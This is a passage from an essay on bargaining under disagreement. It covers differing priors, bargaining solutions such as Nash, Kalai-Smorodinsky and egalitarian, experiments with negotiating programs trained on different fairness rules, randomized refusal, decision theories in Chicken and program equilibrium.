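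The inference works only because Ann and Bob agree about the urn. If Ann thought most balls were white and Bob thought most were black, they could explain their reasoning in full and still disagree. So two people who follow Bayes' rule and openly go on disagreeing must have started from different priors, and sharing what they know won't resolve the disagreement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the resulting difficulty the prior selection problem. The standard way to solve games with private information requires each player to know the others' priors. But many priors are reasonable, and no rule of individual rationality picks out one of them. A machine learning system's prior might depend on its random initial weights, or on which opponents it happened to meet in training. One system might then believe that its threat is credible while another takes it for a bluff. The two could try to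 agree on a common prior, but any choice would favour one of them, so they would first have to bargain over the prior.

Shared experience can bring different priors together, but only if the parties get enough of it. Firms that trade every day soon have a long record to learn from, while states that have never fought each other have almost none. A fight would settle the states' disagreement, but they want to avoid one.

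### When optimism causes delay

Optimism can rule out every deal. But Yildiz showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that two parties who stay optimistic will often still reach a deal when their optimism is about the bargaining itself.

In his model, two parties divide something that shrinks with each round of delay. In every round, one of them is chosen at random to make an offer. This is an advantage, because the other party will accept anything slightly better than waiting. Each party may overestimate their own chance of making the later offers, and each knows that the other does so.

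Suppose Ann and Bob's 100 units shrink by 30% overnight and become worthless after the second day. Each is certain that they will make the offer on the second day, when the other will accept anything. Each therefore expects 70 units from waiting, so they can't agree on the first day. Now suppose the units last for four days and each is always certain that they will make every later offer. The table gives the calculation, working backward from the last day.

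| Day | Units left | What each expects from waiting | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 0 | Whoever makes the offer takes everything |
| 3 | 49 | 34.3 | No deal, since 2 × 34.3 is more than 49 |
| 2 | 70 | 34.3 | A deal, with 35.7 for whoever makes the offer |
| 1 | 100 | 35.7 | A deal, with 64.3 for whoever makes the offer |

On the first day, each party is still certain of making the offer on the second. But each also knows that the other will by then be equally confident of making the offer on the last day, and so will want 34.3 units to settle on the second. That leaves 35.7 units for the party who makes the offer, which is too little to be worth waiting for.

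Yildiz's immediate-agreement theorem generalises the example. If both parties know that they will stay optimistic for long enough, and events during the bargaining don't change their beliefs about later rounds, they agree at once. The number of rounds needed depends on how much is lost to delay. If each round of delay shrinks what is left by 1%, about 70 rounds of optimism are enough.

Optimism still causes delay when a deadline is close, as in the two-day example. The final offer is then worth so much that both parties wait for the chance to make it, and Yildiz's survey reports that they can lose about half of what they are dividing. The theorem is also less reassuring when parties are optimistic about a fight rather than about later offers. Yildiz found an example in which such parties still agree at once, but he accepts that someone optimistic about an alternative to the deal may wait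 to take it. He also assumes that each party can see how optimistic the other is. If they couldn't, each would gain by exaggerating their optimism, which could by itself delay a deal.

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) shows that learning is another cause of delay. Someone who believes their position is strong expects the other side to see evidence of it and change their mind. Suppose Ann thinks she has a 70% chance of making each offer, as if she had watched ten earlier rounds and made seven of the offers. Bob thinks he has a 60% chance, as if he had watched ten different rounds and made six. Ann expects to make seven of the next ten offers, which would raise Bob's estimate of her chance from 40% to 55%. Bob expects her to make only four, which would lower her own estimate from 70% to 55%. Each therefore has a reason to delay agreement until the other has revised their estimate.

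Under Yildiz's equations, if each round of delay loses 1% of the total, Ann and Bob pass up five opportunities and settle at the sixth, after losing about 5 of their 100 units. They know from the beginning when they will settle. They settle long before they agree about the odds, since their combined optimism has fallen only from 0.3 to 0.2, because by then another round would change their opinions too little to justify losing another 1%. If their initial beliefs rested on a hundred remembered rounds each instead of ten, neither would expect to persuade the other and they would settle immediately. So in this model, parties who are more open to evidence can take longer to reach a deal.

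### Turning a disagreement into a deal

People with different beliefs can also make deals that people with the same beliefs would have no reason to make. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They could agree that Ann gets all 100 units if it rains and Bob gets them all if it doesn't. Given their own beliefs, each would expect to get 80 units on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

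A contract like this can sometimes replace a fight. If fighting costs each side 10 units, and Ann puts her chance of winning at 0.7 while Bob puts his at 0.6, no fixed split of the 100 units is acceptable to both. But they may agree that a harmless war game would have the same winner as the real fight. If the winner of the game gets all 100 units, Ann expects 70 and Bob expects 60, which is 10 more than each expects from fighting. This works only if both can credibly commit not to start the real fight after losing the game.

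In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yıldız (2002) proved a more general result for two people sharing the risk in their assets. If they take turns making offers that expire at once, and can write contracts on every event that affects their income or that they disagree about, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium. He concluded that earlier theories in which optimism causes delay had implicitly ruled out side bets. Some litigants make such bets through high-low agreements, in which they go to trial but agree in advance on one payment if the defendant loses and a smaller one if he wins. This lets them bet on the verdict while protecting both from an extreme award.

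The same reasoning affects how a machine should treat two people who delegate their decisions to it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what a Pareto-efficient policy looks like for a machine whose principals (the people it acts for) have different priors. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake.

In their example, half a cake is worth 20 to each principal and a whole cake is worth 30. One principal, whom we can call Ann, is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other, Bob, is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

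A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this policy. If Ann's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is lower, Bob does. According to Critch's result, a policy is Pareto-efficient only if there are starting weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> for which it always picks the action that maximises

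*w*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) × *E*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*) × *E*<sub>B</sub>

Here *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability Ann's prior gave to what the machine has observed so far, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the utility she would expect from the action given her own beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. The machine therefore uses each principal's own beliefs to evaluate that principal's interests, and gives more weight to whoever predicted its observations better. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the machine gives Ann the cake.

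This can leave one principal with almost no influence. After ten independent observations that Ann thought nine times as likely as Bob did, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times his. Bob accepted that risk because he considered it negligible, but he will probably regret doing so if it happens. Critch and Russell say that making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the principals still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know each other's priors and have finished learning from their disagreement. If hearing how sure Ann is of a red cake would make Bob less sure of a green one, they should discuss their beliefs before betting.

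### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ann and Bob both prefer the rain contract to an even split, but at least one of them must be wrong about the rain. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his main example, the people of a poor, traditional country all want a bridge to a rich neighbour, and an international organisation will pay for it. Some expect the bridge to bring so much trade that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. Others expect it to add only a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact, which is what they want. Mongin argues that the organisation can't justify the bridge by pointing out that everyone wants it, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

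He argues against the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if all its members do. In his view, a preference matters only because of the reasons behind it, and conflicting reasons give an impartial observer no basis for acting. This doesn't mean that the observer should oppose the bridge.

Mutual optimism about a fight has the same structure. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe two men who both want a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning it. They wouldn't fight if their beliefs were similar, yet a simple reading of the Pareto principle implies that society should prefer the duel. Likewise, if Ann expects 60 units from fighting and Bob expects 50, both prefer a fight to a split that gives her 55 and him 45.

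Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a stricter test. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must be some single belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. The rain contract fails this test against an even split, because Ann would need the chance of rain to be above one half and Bob would need it to be below. The fight fails too, because no single probability of victory makes it better for both than 55 and 45. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) develops another proposal from work by Danan and colleagues, which is to respect unanimity only when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. That would exclude most bargains, since the parties usually want opposite things.

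Even an agreement about probabilities may deserve little weight. If Ann and Bob had both drawn white balls from Mongin's urn, both would have said that an even number was only 10% likely, but an observer who knew the set-up could have inferred that the number was certain to be even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance".

Mongin's objection concerns an observer who has to decide what is good for a group. Such an observer has good reason not to count the rain contract's 160 units of expected value as real wealth, because Ann and Bob will have only 100 units between them whatever the weather. The objection doesn't show that Ann would be irrational to sign, since the contract is an excellent deal by her own beliefs. It matters to someone designing a machine like Critch's, who could otherwise report large gains for both principals even though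 one of them will be ruined. The objection is weaker when the alternative is a fight. The war game is also a bet on incompatible beliefs, but it leaves 100 units for somebody to use, while the fight leaves 80.

### Disputes that no later event settles

Contracts of this kind need an event that both parties can observe and to which they assign different probabilities. Disputes about values often don't provide one. If Ann thinks that fairness means equal shares and Bob thinks that it means shares by need, they can't carry out a contract that divides the units according to whichever view is correct, because no event they can observe would show which one is. They could let a panel of philosophers decide and bet on its verdict, but the result would only show who was better at predicting the panel.

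If two principals have different utilities but the same beliefs, they give the same probability to everything the machine observes. Under Critch and Russell's formula, their relative weights then never change. They still have to agree on the weights at the start, which is an ordinary bargaining problem.

People can agree on every observable fact and still disagree about decision theory. Suppose Ann, a causal theorist, and Bob, an evidential theorist, watch a thousand people face Newcomb's problem. Both expect those who take only the opaque box to leave richer, and that is what happens, so neither has a reason to change their mind. They also have no reason to bet on the predictor's accuracy, because they already agree about it.

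People with different values can still trade directly, as Victoria and Paul did. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider trade based on different tastes less suspect than trade based on incompatible beliefs, because tastes can't be mistaken. But when Ann and Bob want the same units and disagree only about how to divide them fairly, they have nothing to exchange or bet on.

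## Different ideas of a fair deal

Economists have proposed several rules for sharing the gains from a bargain. Each has a serious argument behind it, but they often lead to different deals. Disputes about fairness are harder to settle because both sides can have a good case.

### Three rules for the same bargain

Suppose each of the 100 units is worth one point to Ann and half a point to Bob, who has no use for more than 80 of them. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. If *a* is Ann's payoff and *b* is Bob's, the deals that waste nothing satisfy *a* + 2*b* = 100, and *b* can't exceed 40.

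A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal from those available. Nash's rule maximises the product of the parties' gains, which here is (100 − 2*b*) × *b*. The product is largest when *b* is 25, so Ann gets 50 points and Bob gets 25. No other deal raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could have hoped for. That maximum is 100 for Ann and 40 for Bob, and the largest fraction they can both have is five ninths. The egalitarian rule gives both the same gain, regardless of their maximums.

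| Rule | Ann's points | Bob's points | Ann's units | Bob's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55.6 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

If Ann insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and Bob on the egalitarian one, together they claim about 122 units when only 100 are available. Each is asking only for what they consider fair. Ann could have asked for far more under the utilitarian rule, which gives her all 100 units because that maximises total utility.

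### What each rule gives up

All three rules are efficient and impartial between the parties. They differ over three further axioms, and each rule violates one of them.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing deals nobody would have chosen does not change the outcome. If Bob could use all 100 units, his best payoff would be 50, and the rule would give Ann 50 and Bob 25, as Nash's rule does. The 80-unit limit removes only deals that give Bob more than 40 points. None of the three rules would have selected those deals, yet the limit lowers Bob's payoff by 2.8 points under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A defender can reply that the limit is relevant, because someone who stands to gain less from the resource has a weaker claim to it.

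Nash's rule violates monotonicity. Suppose a new technique lets Ann and Bob reach payoffs of 80 and 20, and they can mix deals by lottery. For every payoff between 20 and 100 that Ann might get, the most Bob can get has gone up. Nash's rule now picks 70 for Ann and 23.3 for Bob, so the improvement leaves Bob worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises both payoffs, to 63.6 and 25.5, and the egalitarian rule gives each party 35.

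The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has only a weak form of monotonicity, under which an improvement in the available payoffs never hurts one party if the best the other could get stays the same. Stastny and colleagues mistakenly list it as having the stronger form, under which no improvement ever hurts anyone. If Ann had been unable to get more than 40 points, the rule would have given her and Bob 33.3 each, and removing her limit would have cut Bob's payoff to 22.2. Of the three rules, only the egalitarian one has the stronger form.

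The egalitarian rule's weakness is that its choice depends on how we measure the payoffs. If we count Bob's payoffs in half-points, his numbers double and nothing else changes, but the rule then picks the deal that gives Ann 50 points and Bob 25 on the original scale. The other two rules pick the same deal on any scale. Comparing Ann's points with Bob's makes sense if they stand for something like years of healthy life, but if they only describe how each of them ranks gambles, the comparison needs a common scale. Ann had the same difficulty when she tried to compare two of her own moral views.

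Among efficient and impartial rules, Nash's is the only one that satisfies both independence and indifference to scale. For two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies both indifference to scale and its own form of monotonicity. Ann can therefore object that Bob's rule relies on a comparison nobody can justify, and Bob can object that hers penalises him for losing options that neither of them wanted. Each also has an interest in finding their own objection stronger, and the students in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments showed the same self-serving bias when they weighed evidence.

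Bargainers may not even agree on the baseline for measuring gains. The post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* points out that splitting the gains evenly rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. In its example, someone who acquires a weapon they don't care about using, but which their opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 under an even split. Similarly, if Ann could make Bob lose 10 points whenever talks failed, Nash's rule would give her 60 points instead of 50 and leave Bob with 20, without her ever having to carry out the threat.

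The post suggests counting only what the parties would choose to do if talks broke down. This would exclude threats that someone makes only to improve their share. But there are often many fallback outcomes of this kind, some better for Ann and some better for Bob, so the parties would also need to agree on a fair way to choose one.

### Programs trained to follow different rules

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when each side builds its own idea of fairness into a negotiating program. Their 2021 experiments used welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome by everyone's payoffs. Each rule above corresponds to a welfare function.

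Games differ in how far impartial formulas for a fair deal help. In a pure coordination problem, such as two friends choosing where to meet when neither has a preference, the players don't need an idea of fairness. In a symmetric bargaining problem, every possible pair of payoffs is also possible with the players' positions reversed, and all impartial formulas recommend tossing a fair coin. In an asymmetric problem, the formulas can rule out some outcomes even if they recommend different ones. For example, if the players can have payoffs of 15 and 10 or of 1 and 11, no impartial formula favours the second pair, which has a smaller total and is worse for the worse-off player.

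The uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky (4 and 1 for Bach, 2 each for Stravinsky) is harder, because the utilitarian formula favours Bach and the egalitarian one favours Stravinsky. Nash's formula favours a coin toss, which gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of these averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

The experiments used four games.

| Game | Can a player gain by cheating? | Do fair rules conflict? |
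|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated uneven Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Uneven Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. The uneven version has cooperation coins, which the players can collect only by stepping on them together, and disagreement coins, which only the player of the matching colour can collect. The players earn the largest total by always collecting cooperation coins, but this benefits one of them more. Under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the player who benefits less can occasionally take a disagreement coin without being punished.

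Some of the programs learned by a method called LOLA, in which each player considers how its own changes will affect what the other learns next. LOLA doesn't use an explicit welfare function. The other programs used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned one policy that maximised a chosen welfare function, either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality, and another that punished the opponent. The program switched to punishment when the opponent seemed to cheat.

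Stastny and colleagues then tested pairs of programs that had trained together and pairs whose members had trained separately. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and 1 meant that the result was the best possible by at least one of the welfare functions in use.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, programs that had trained separately usually cooperated. In the two games where fair rules conflict, they did slightly worse if they followed the same welfare function and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA was given no rule, but in the uneven Bach or Stravinsky some of its training runs settled on one concert and some on the other, so programs from different runs often failed to meet. In the uneven Coin Game, the tit-for-tat programs sometimes wrongly treated an opponent's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

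To avoid this, Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive programs, which can follow any of several welfare functions on a list. Such a program starts with one of them. If its opponent appears to be following a different one on the list, the program picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no function on the list would explain. The table gives the scores in the uneven Coin Game.

| One player's rules | Other player: total only | Other player: equality-adjusted only | Other player: both |
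|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality-adjusted only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two inflexible players with different rules scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on who had which rule, probably because the game favours one player. In the pair that scored 0.12, each player probably followed the rule that suited itself, while in the pair that scored 0.92, each probably followed the rule that suited the other, so neither had anything to punish. Deferring to the other player wouldn't help in Bach or Stravinsky, where each friend would go alone to the other's favourite concert.

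Making one player in the worst pair flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. In the uneven Bach or Stravinsky game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

The experiments show that separately trained programs can fail in this way, but not how often they would fail in practice. The programs were small networks playing simple games, and they had exact information about each other's payoffs. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including those in which a program trained to maximise the total payoff learned the egalitarian outcome instead. A language model trained on human writing would probably start with some shared human ideas of fairness, which could make such clashes rarer or only change what they are about.

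### Why flexibility invites exploitation

A program that accepts more than one rule for a fair deal does better against an opponent with a different rule, but it does so by conceding. If Ann's program will follow either of two rules and Bob's will follow only the one he prefers, they will end up following Bob's. Both Ann and Bob therefore have a reason to limit the rules their programs accept.

Stastny and colleagues show that this defect is not specific to their program. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Suppose the friend who likes Bach follows a policy from an equilibrium in which both go to Bach, and the other follows one from an equilibrium in which both go to Stravinsky. When these policies meet, the first friend can't average more than 2 per concert, which is what he would get in the Stravinsky equilibrium. If he could, he would also gain by switching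 to his Bach policy in that equilibrium, so it wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second friend can't average more than 1, the payoff from the Bach equilibrium.

A policy that beats this limit against people with other rules can't belong to such an equilibrium, and some player can exploit it. Policies that do belong to one can still fall far below the limit. For example, each player might punish the other forever after the first departure from their own rule. This works perfectly between players who share a rule, but players with different rules eventually punish each other forever, though neither tried to cheat.

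### What people consider fair

Experiments with people show that competing ideas of fairness can arise even in a very simple bargain. In a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If the players couldn't agree, neither got any tickets. When each knew only their own prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared around 80 tickets for the player with the smaller prize, a split that gives each player $4 on average.

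Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are, because they don't compare one person's winnings with another's. The players who settled near 80 evidently did compare winnings. Knowing more about each other gave them a second reasonable standard, and each standard favoured a different player.

Ideas of fairness also vary between societies. Henrich and colleagues (2001) compared 15 small-scale societies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who rarely refused even low offers, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. The researchers connected this with local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift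 creates an obligation.

In more typical experiments, people nearly always accept an offer of half, and they accept less often as the offer shrinks. *Ultimatum game*, an article on how different decision theories handle the game, gives acceptance rates from one study in which players divided $10.

| Offer | People who accepted | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
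| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A proposer who cared only about money would do best by offering $5, though offering $4 would earn just 6 cents less on average. People are much more willing to accept $2 if they know the experimenter didn't allow a higher offer. This suggests they object to the proposer's choice and not just to getting a small share.

### Refusing some of the time

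The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a more lenient version of this behaviour. Suppose Bob offers Ann 40 of 100 units, keeping 60 for himself, and she thinks 50 each is fair. Accepting every such offer would give him a reason to make them, but if she refused everything below 50, she would get nothing from someone who sincerely thought 49 was fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts this offer with a probability just below 50/60, or about 83%. Bob then averages slightly less than 50, so he gains nothing by asking for more than she thinks fair. Ann averages about 33, compared with nothing if she always refused.

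The probability has to be slightly below 50/60 because at exactly 50/60 Bob would be indifferent between the two offers. In general, Ann divides what she thinks Bob should get by what he is trying to keep, and accepts with a probability just below the result. She accepts an offer of 30 with a probability just below 50/70, or 71%, which is much higher than the 45% in the experiment. Bob still averages less when he offers less, as long as Ann goes slightly further below the ratio for each smaller offer.

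This calculation assumes that Bob gets nothing if bargaining fails. In their original dispute, a fight gave him 10 units, so Ann would have to accept 40 less than 80% of the time to keep his average below 50. If failure is much worse for Bob, she can refuse less often. In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Samin (2024) applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which a fair agreement is worth 2 to each driver, winning is worth 5 and a crash is worth −100. If a driver's opponent has committed to drive straight, the driver can swerve about 97% of the time and let both crash the other 3%, which leaves the opponent slightly worse off on average than a fair agreement would.

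The rule leads to few refusals if the parties' ideas of fairness are close. If Bob sincerely offers 49, Ann refuses only about 2% of the time. Refusals are much more common in the bargain where Bob gets half a point from each unit. If Ann offers him the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, she keeps 55.6 points when he thinks she should have 33.3, so he refuses about 40% of the time. If he offers her the egalitarian deal, she refuses about a third of the time. Both are sincere, but the rule treats sincere and exploitative proposers alike, because otherwise anyone could gain by pretending to be sincere.

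The rule protects Ann only if her refusals are final. If Bob can return with a better offer whenever she refuses, and she draws a fresh random number each time, he can start with a very low offer and raise it gradually until she happens to accept. If she commits to accepting nothing less than half after her first refusal, he can still ask for 90 units first and settle for 50 if she refuses, which gives him about 72 on average. But if her refusals are final, she will also turn away people who have learned something new and have an honest reason to return.

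A proposer's best offer also depends on the mix of responders they might meet. *Ultimatum game* considers responders who accept $3 out of $10 about 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts $3 about 90% of the time, offering $3 becomes more profitable than offering $5. The other responders then have a reason to refuse more often than Yudkowsky's rule recommends, which may partly explain why people respond so harshly to low offers. *Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles of rational choice.

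### Meeting at a worse deal

Refusing at random means that some bargains fail. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way for people with different ideas of fairness to agree every time, though on a deal that wastes some of the possible gains. He suggested accepting an unfair deal only if the other party also does worse than they would under the deal you consider fair.

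He imagines two players who would each get 12 by cooperating fully and 8 by not cooperating at all. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks a fair division gives 11 to the first player and 13 to the second. If the first player accepted that division, other people would have a reason to claim similar views. But the first player can safely accept 10 if the second gets 11. Both then get more than 8, but the second gets less than 12 and so gains nothing by having claimed more.

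Each party could prepare a list of deals, starting with the one they think is fair. Each later deal is worse for both parties, but the party who made the list loses more. In Yudkowsky's example, the list starts with 100 each, then gives its maker 98 and the other party 99, then 96 and 98. The two parties go down their lists until they find a deal both can accept, or stop if the terms become too lopsided.

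Ann and Bob could use this method when she favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and he favours the egalitarian one. She won't let him have more than 22.2 points, and he won't let her have more than 33.3. They could settle just below those limits, with about 33 units for Ann, about 44 for Bob and about 23 unused. Both would still do much better than if they got nothing.

In a comment on the proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested that Ann and Bob meet exactly at the limits, so that each gets what the other considers fair. This is also the most that Stastny and colleagues' limit allows when two inflexible policies meet. But Ann's demand then affects only Bob's payoff. She could claim that he deserves almost nothing and lose nothing by it, so she might do it out of malice or as a threat. Yudkowsky's version reduces her own payoff if she demands too much.

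The size of that payment involves a compromise. Suppose that for every point a party gets below what it thinks is fair, it takes an extra fraction of a point from the other party.

| Extra points taken per point of shortfall | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 | 32.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.3 | 27.5 | 13.8 |

A larger penalty discourages exaggeration more strongly but wastes more points when both people are sincere. Even with a larger penalty, exaggeration can hurt the other person more than the one who exaggerates. With the penalty at 0.1, if Ann exaggerated by claiming that the fair payoffs were 70 for her and 15 for Bob, she would get 31.1 points instead of 32.0, and Bob would get 11.1 instead of 19.9. Bob would lose almost ten times as much as Ann, so she could still threaten him.

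Outside opportunities can weaken the method further. If Ann considers the price too low and sells Bob half as many goods as he wanted, he is worse off only if he can't buy the rest on the same terms elsewhere. Yudkowsky therefore says a party must count everything the other could do after the deal.

### Why someone might refuse to take part

Going down the lists together avoids the worst outcome without rewarding larger demands, but only if both parties agree to do it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that one party may prefer to keep the risk of a fight. Its example is Clippy, an AI system that doesn't share human values and is confident that a friendlier system will back down. If Clippy agrees to the method, the friendlier system no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy may do better by refusing.

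The earlier Chicken payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose Bob plans to hold out for 70 units and thinks there is a 90% chance that Ann will yield. He expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 units. Now suppose the method would give each of them 25 units instead of 10 if both held out. If Ann's behaviour stayed the same, Bob would expect 65.5 units and would take part. But if the higher payoff when both hold out made Ann yield only 60% of the time, he would expect 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 25 = 52 units.

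Ann could promise not to demand more if Bob takes part than she would if he didn't. To trust this promise, Bob would need to know what she would have demanded if he hadn't taken part, which is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment. The objection to taking part doesn't apply to everyone, since someone who already expects a fight has much less to lose. It applies most strongly to people who are confident that their opponents will give in, and these people are also the most likely to make aggressive demands.

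Ann can refuse some of the time without Bob's consent, but this influences him only if he considers how she will respond when he chooses his offer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that he may deliberately avoid considering it. Ann doesn't let her policy depend on his demand, because he could then exploit her, and he can reason the same way about her. If Bob has already committed to offering 40 without considering her policy, her refusals can't change his offer, and each one leaves both of them with nothing.

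## Different decision theories and the timing of commitments

Whether Ann should refuse an offer that Bob has already committed to depends on what makes a choice rational, and the main decision theories disagree about that.

A new game of Chicken shows how the decision theories differ. If Ann and Bob both yield, they get 50 units each. If only one dares, that player gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both dare, they get nothing. Suppose that Bob predicted yesterday what Ann would do, and that his predictions about her are right 90% of the time. He then sealed his best reply in a letter that binds him. If he expected her to yield, he committed to daring, and if he expected her to dare, he committed to yielding.

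Suppose Ann has to choose without opening the letter. Under causal decision theory, she treats its contents as fixed, since her choice can't change them. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob yielded, daring is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 units and yielding is worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29, so she yields. Under evidential decision theory, she treats her choice as evidence about the letter's contents, and she dares. If she dares, Bob probably foresaw it and yielded, so daring is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. If she yields, he probably foresaw that and dared, so yielding is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23.

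If she opens the letter first and finds that Bob dared, she should yield under both theories, because 20 units are better than none and her choice gives her no further evidence about the letter.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even after learning more. If Ann's policy is to dare whatever she reads, Bob will foresee this and yield 90% of the time, so she gets 72 on average. If her policy is to dare when he has yielded and yield when he has dared, Bob will foresee that and dare 90% of the time, leaving her with 20. She gets 80 the other 10% of the time, for an average of 26. So an updateless Ann dares even after reading in the letter that Bob has dared. She then gets nothing, because this is one of the rare cases in which Bob misjudged her.

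| Theory | Letter sealed | Letter open, and Bob has dared |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yield, if she thinks it less than 40% likely that Bob yielded | Yield |
| Evidential | Dare | Yield |
| Updateless | Dare | Dare |

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that two standard decision theories are unsuitable as models for advanced AI systems. They considered policy selection a promising research direction, in which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. They also pointed to logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a calculation had a different result from its actual one. If Bob predicts Ann by working through her reasoning, she needs something like this to compare two policies, because she has to suppose that the same reasoning could lead to either.

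### Cooperation without a shared theory

Ann and Bob can often avoid the disagreement if they can bind themselves before anyone moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each gets 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 70 and the other gets 10. A causal theorist who can only choose between cooperating and cheating will cheat. But suppose each player instead submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting. In 1984, McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise.

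If Ann submits this program, Bob can reason as follows:

1. If he submits the same program, each program finds a match and cooperates, so he gets 50.
2. If he submits anything else, Ann's program finds a difference and cheats, so he gets at most 30.
3. He should therefore submit the same program.

Ann can reason the same way about Bob, so neither gains by changing programs if the other doesn't. Tennenholtz (2004) called such a pair a program equilibrium. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, this reasoning requires only causal decision theory. Bob's choice of program affects what Ann's program does because her program reads his.

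An exact match is a fragile test, since one extra space in Bob's code would make both programs cheat. A less fragile program either cooperates if it can prove that the other will, or simulates the other and copies what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so each can skip the simulation and cooperate in a small random fraction of cases.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is that programs can make any outcome of the original game stable as long as each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. If the programs share a source of random numbers, the same is true of lotteries over outcomes.

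In the new game of Chicken, each player can hold the other down to 20 units by daring. Suppose Ann and Bob both submit a program that carries out some agreed division if the codes match and dares if they don't. Anyone who submits a different program faces an opponent who dares, and so gets at most 20. Every efficient division that gives each player at least 20 is therefore stable, whether it is 50 and 50 or 80 and 20. Some wasteful arrangements are stable too. If the programs toss a coin to decide between 50 units each and a fight, each player averages 25, and neither gains by switching programs on their own.

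The theorem shows that Ann and Bob could trust each other to carry out almost any deal, but it doesn't determine which deal they should write into their programs. If each writes a program that divides the units 60 to 40 in their own favour, the codes don't match and both programs dare. The same difficulty arises even in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can use a shared lottery. If both cooperate three quarters of the time and Ann alone cheats the rest of the time, she averages 55 and Bob averages 40. Both do better than if they both always cheated, and Ann prefers this deal to 50 each.

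### Two confident players

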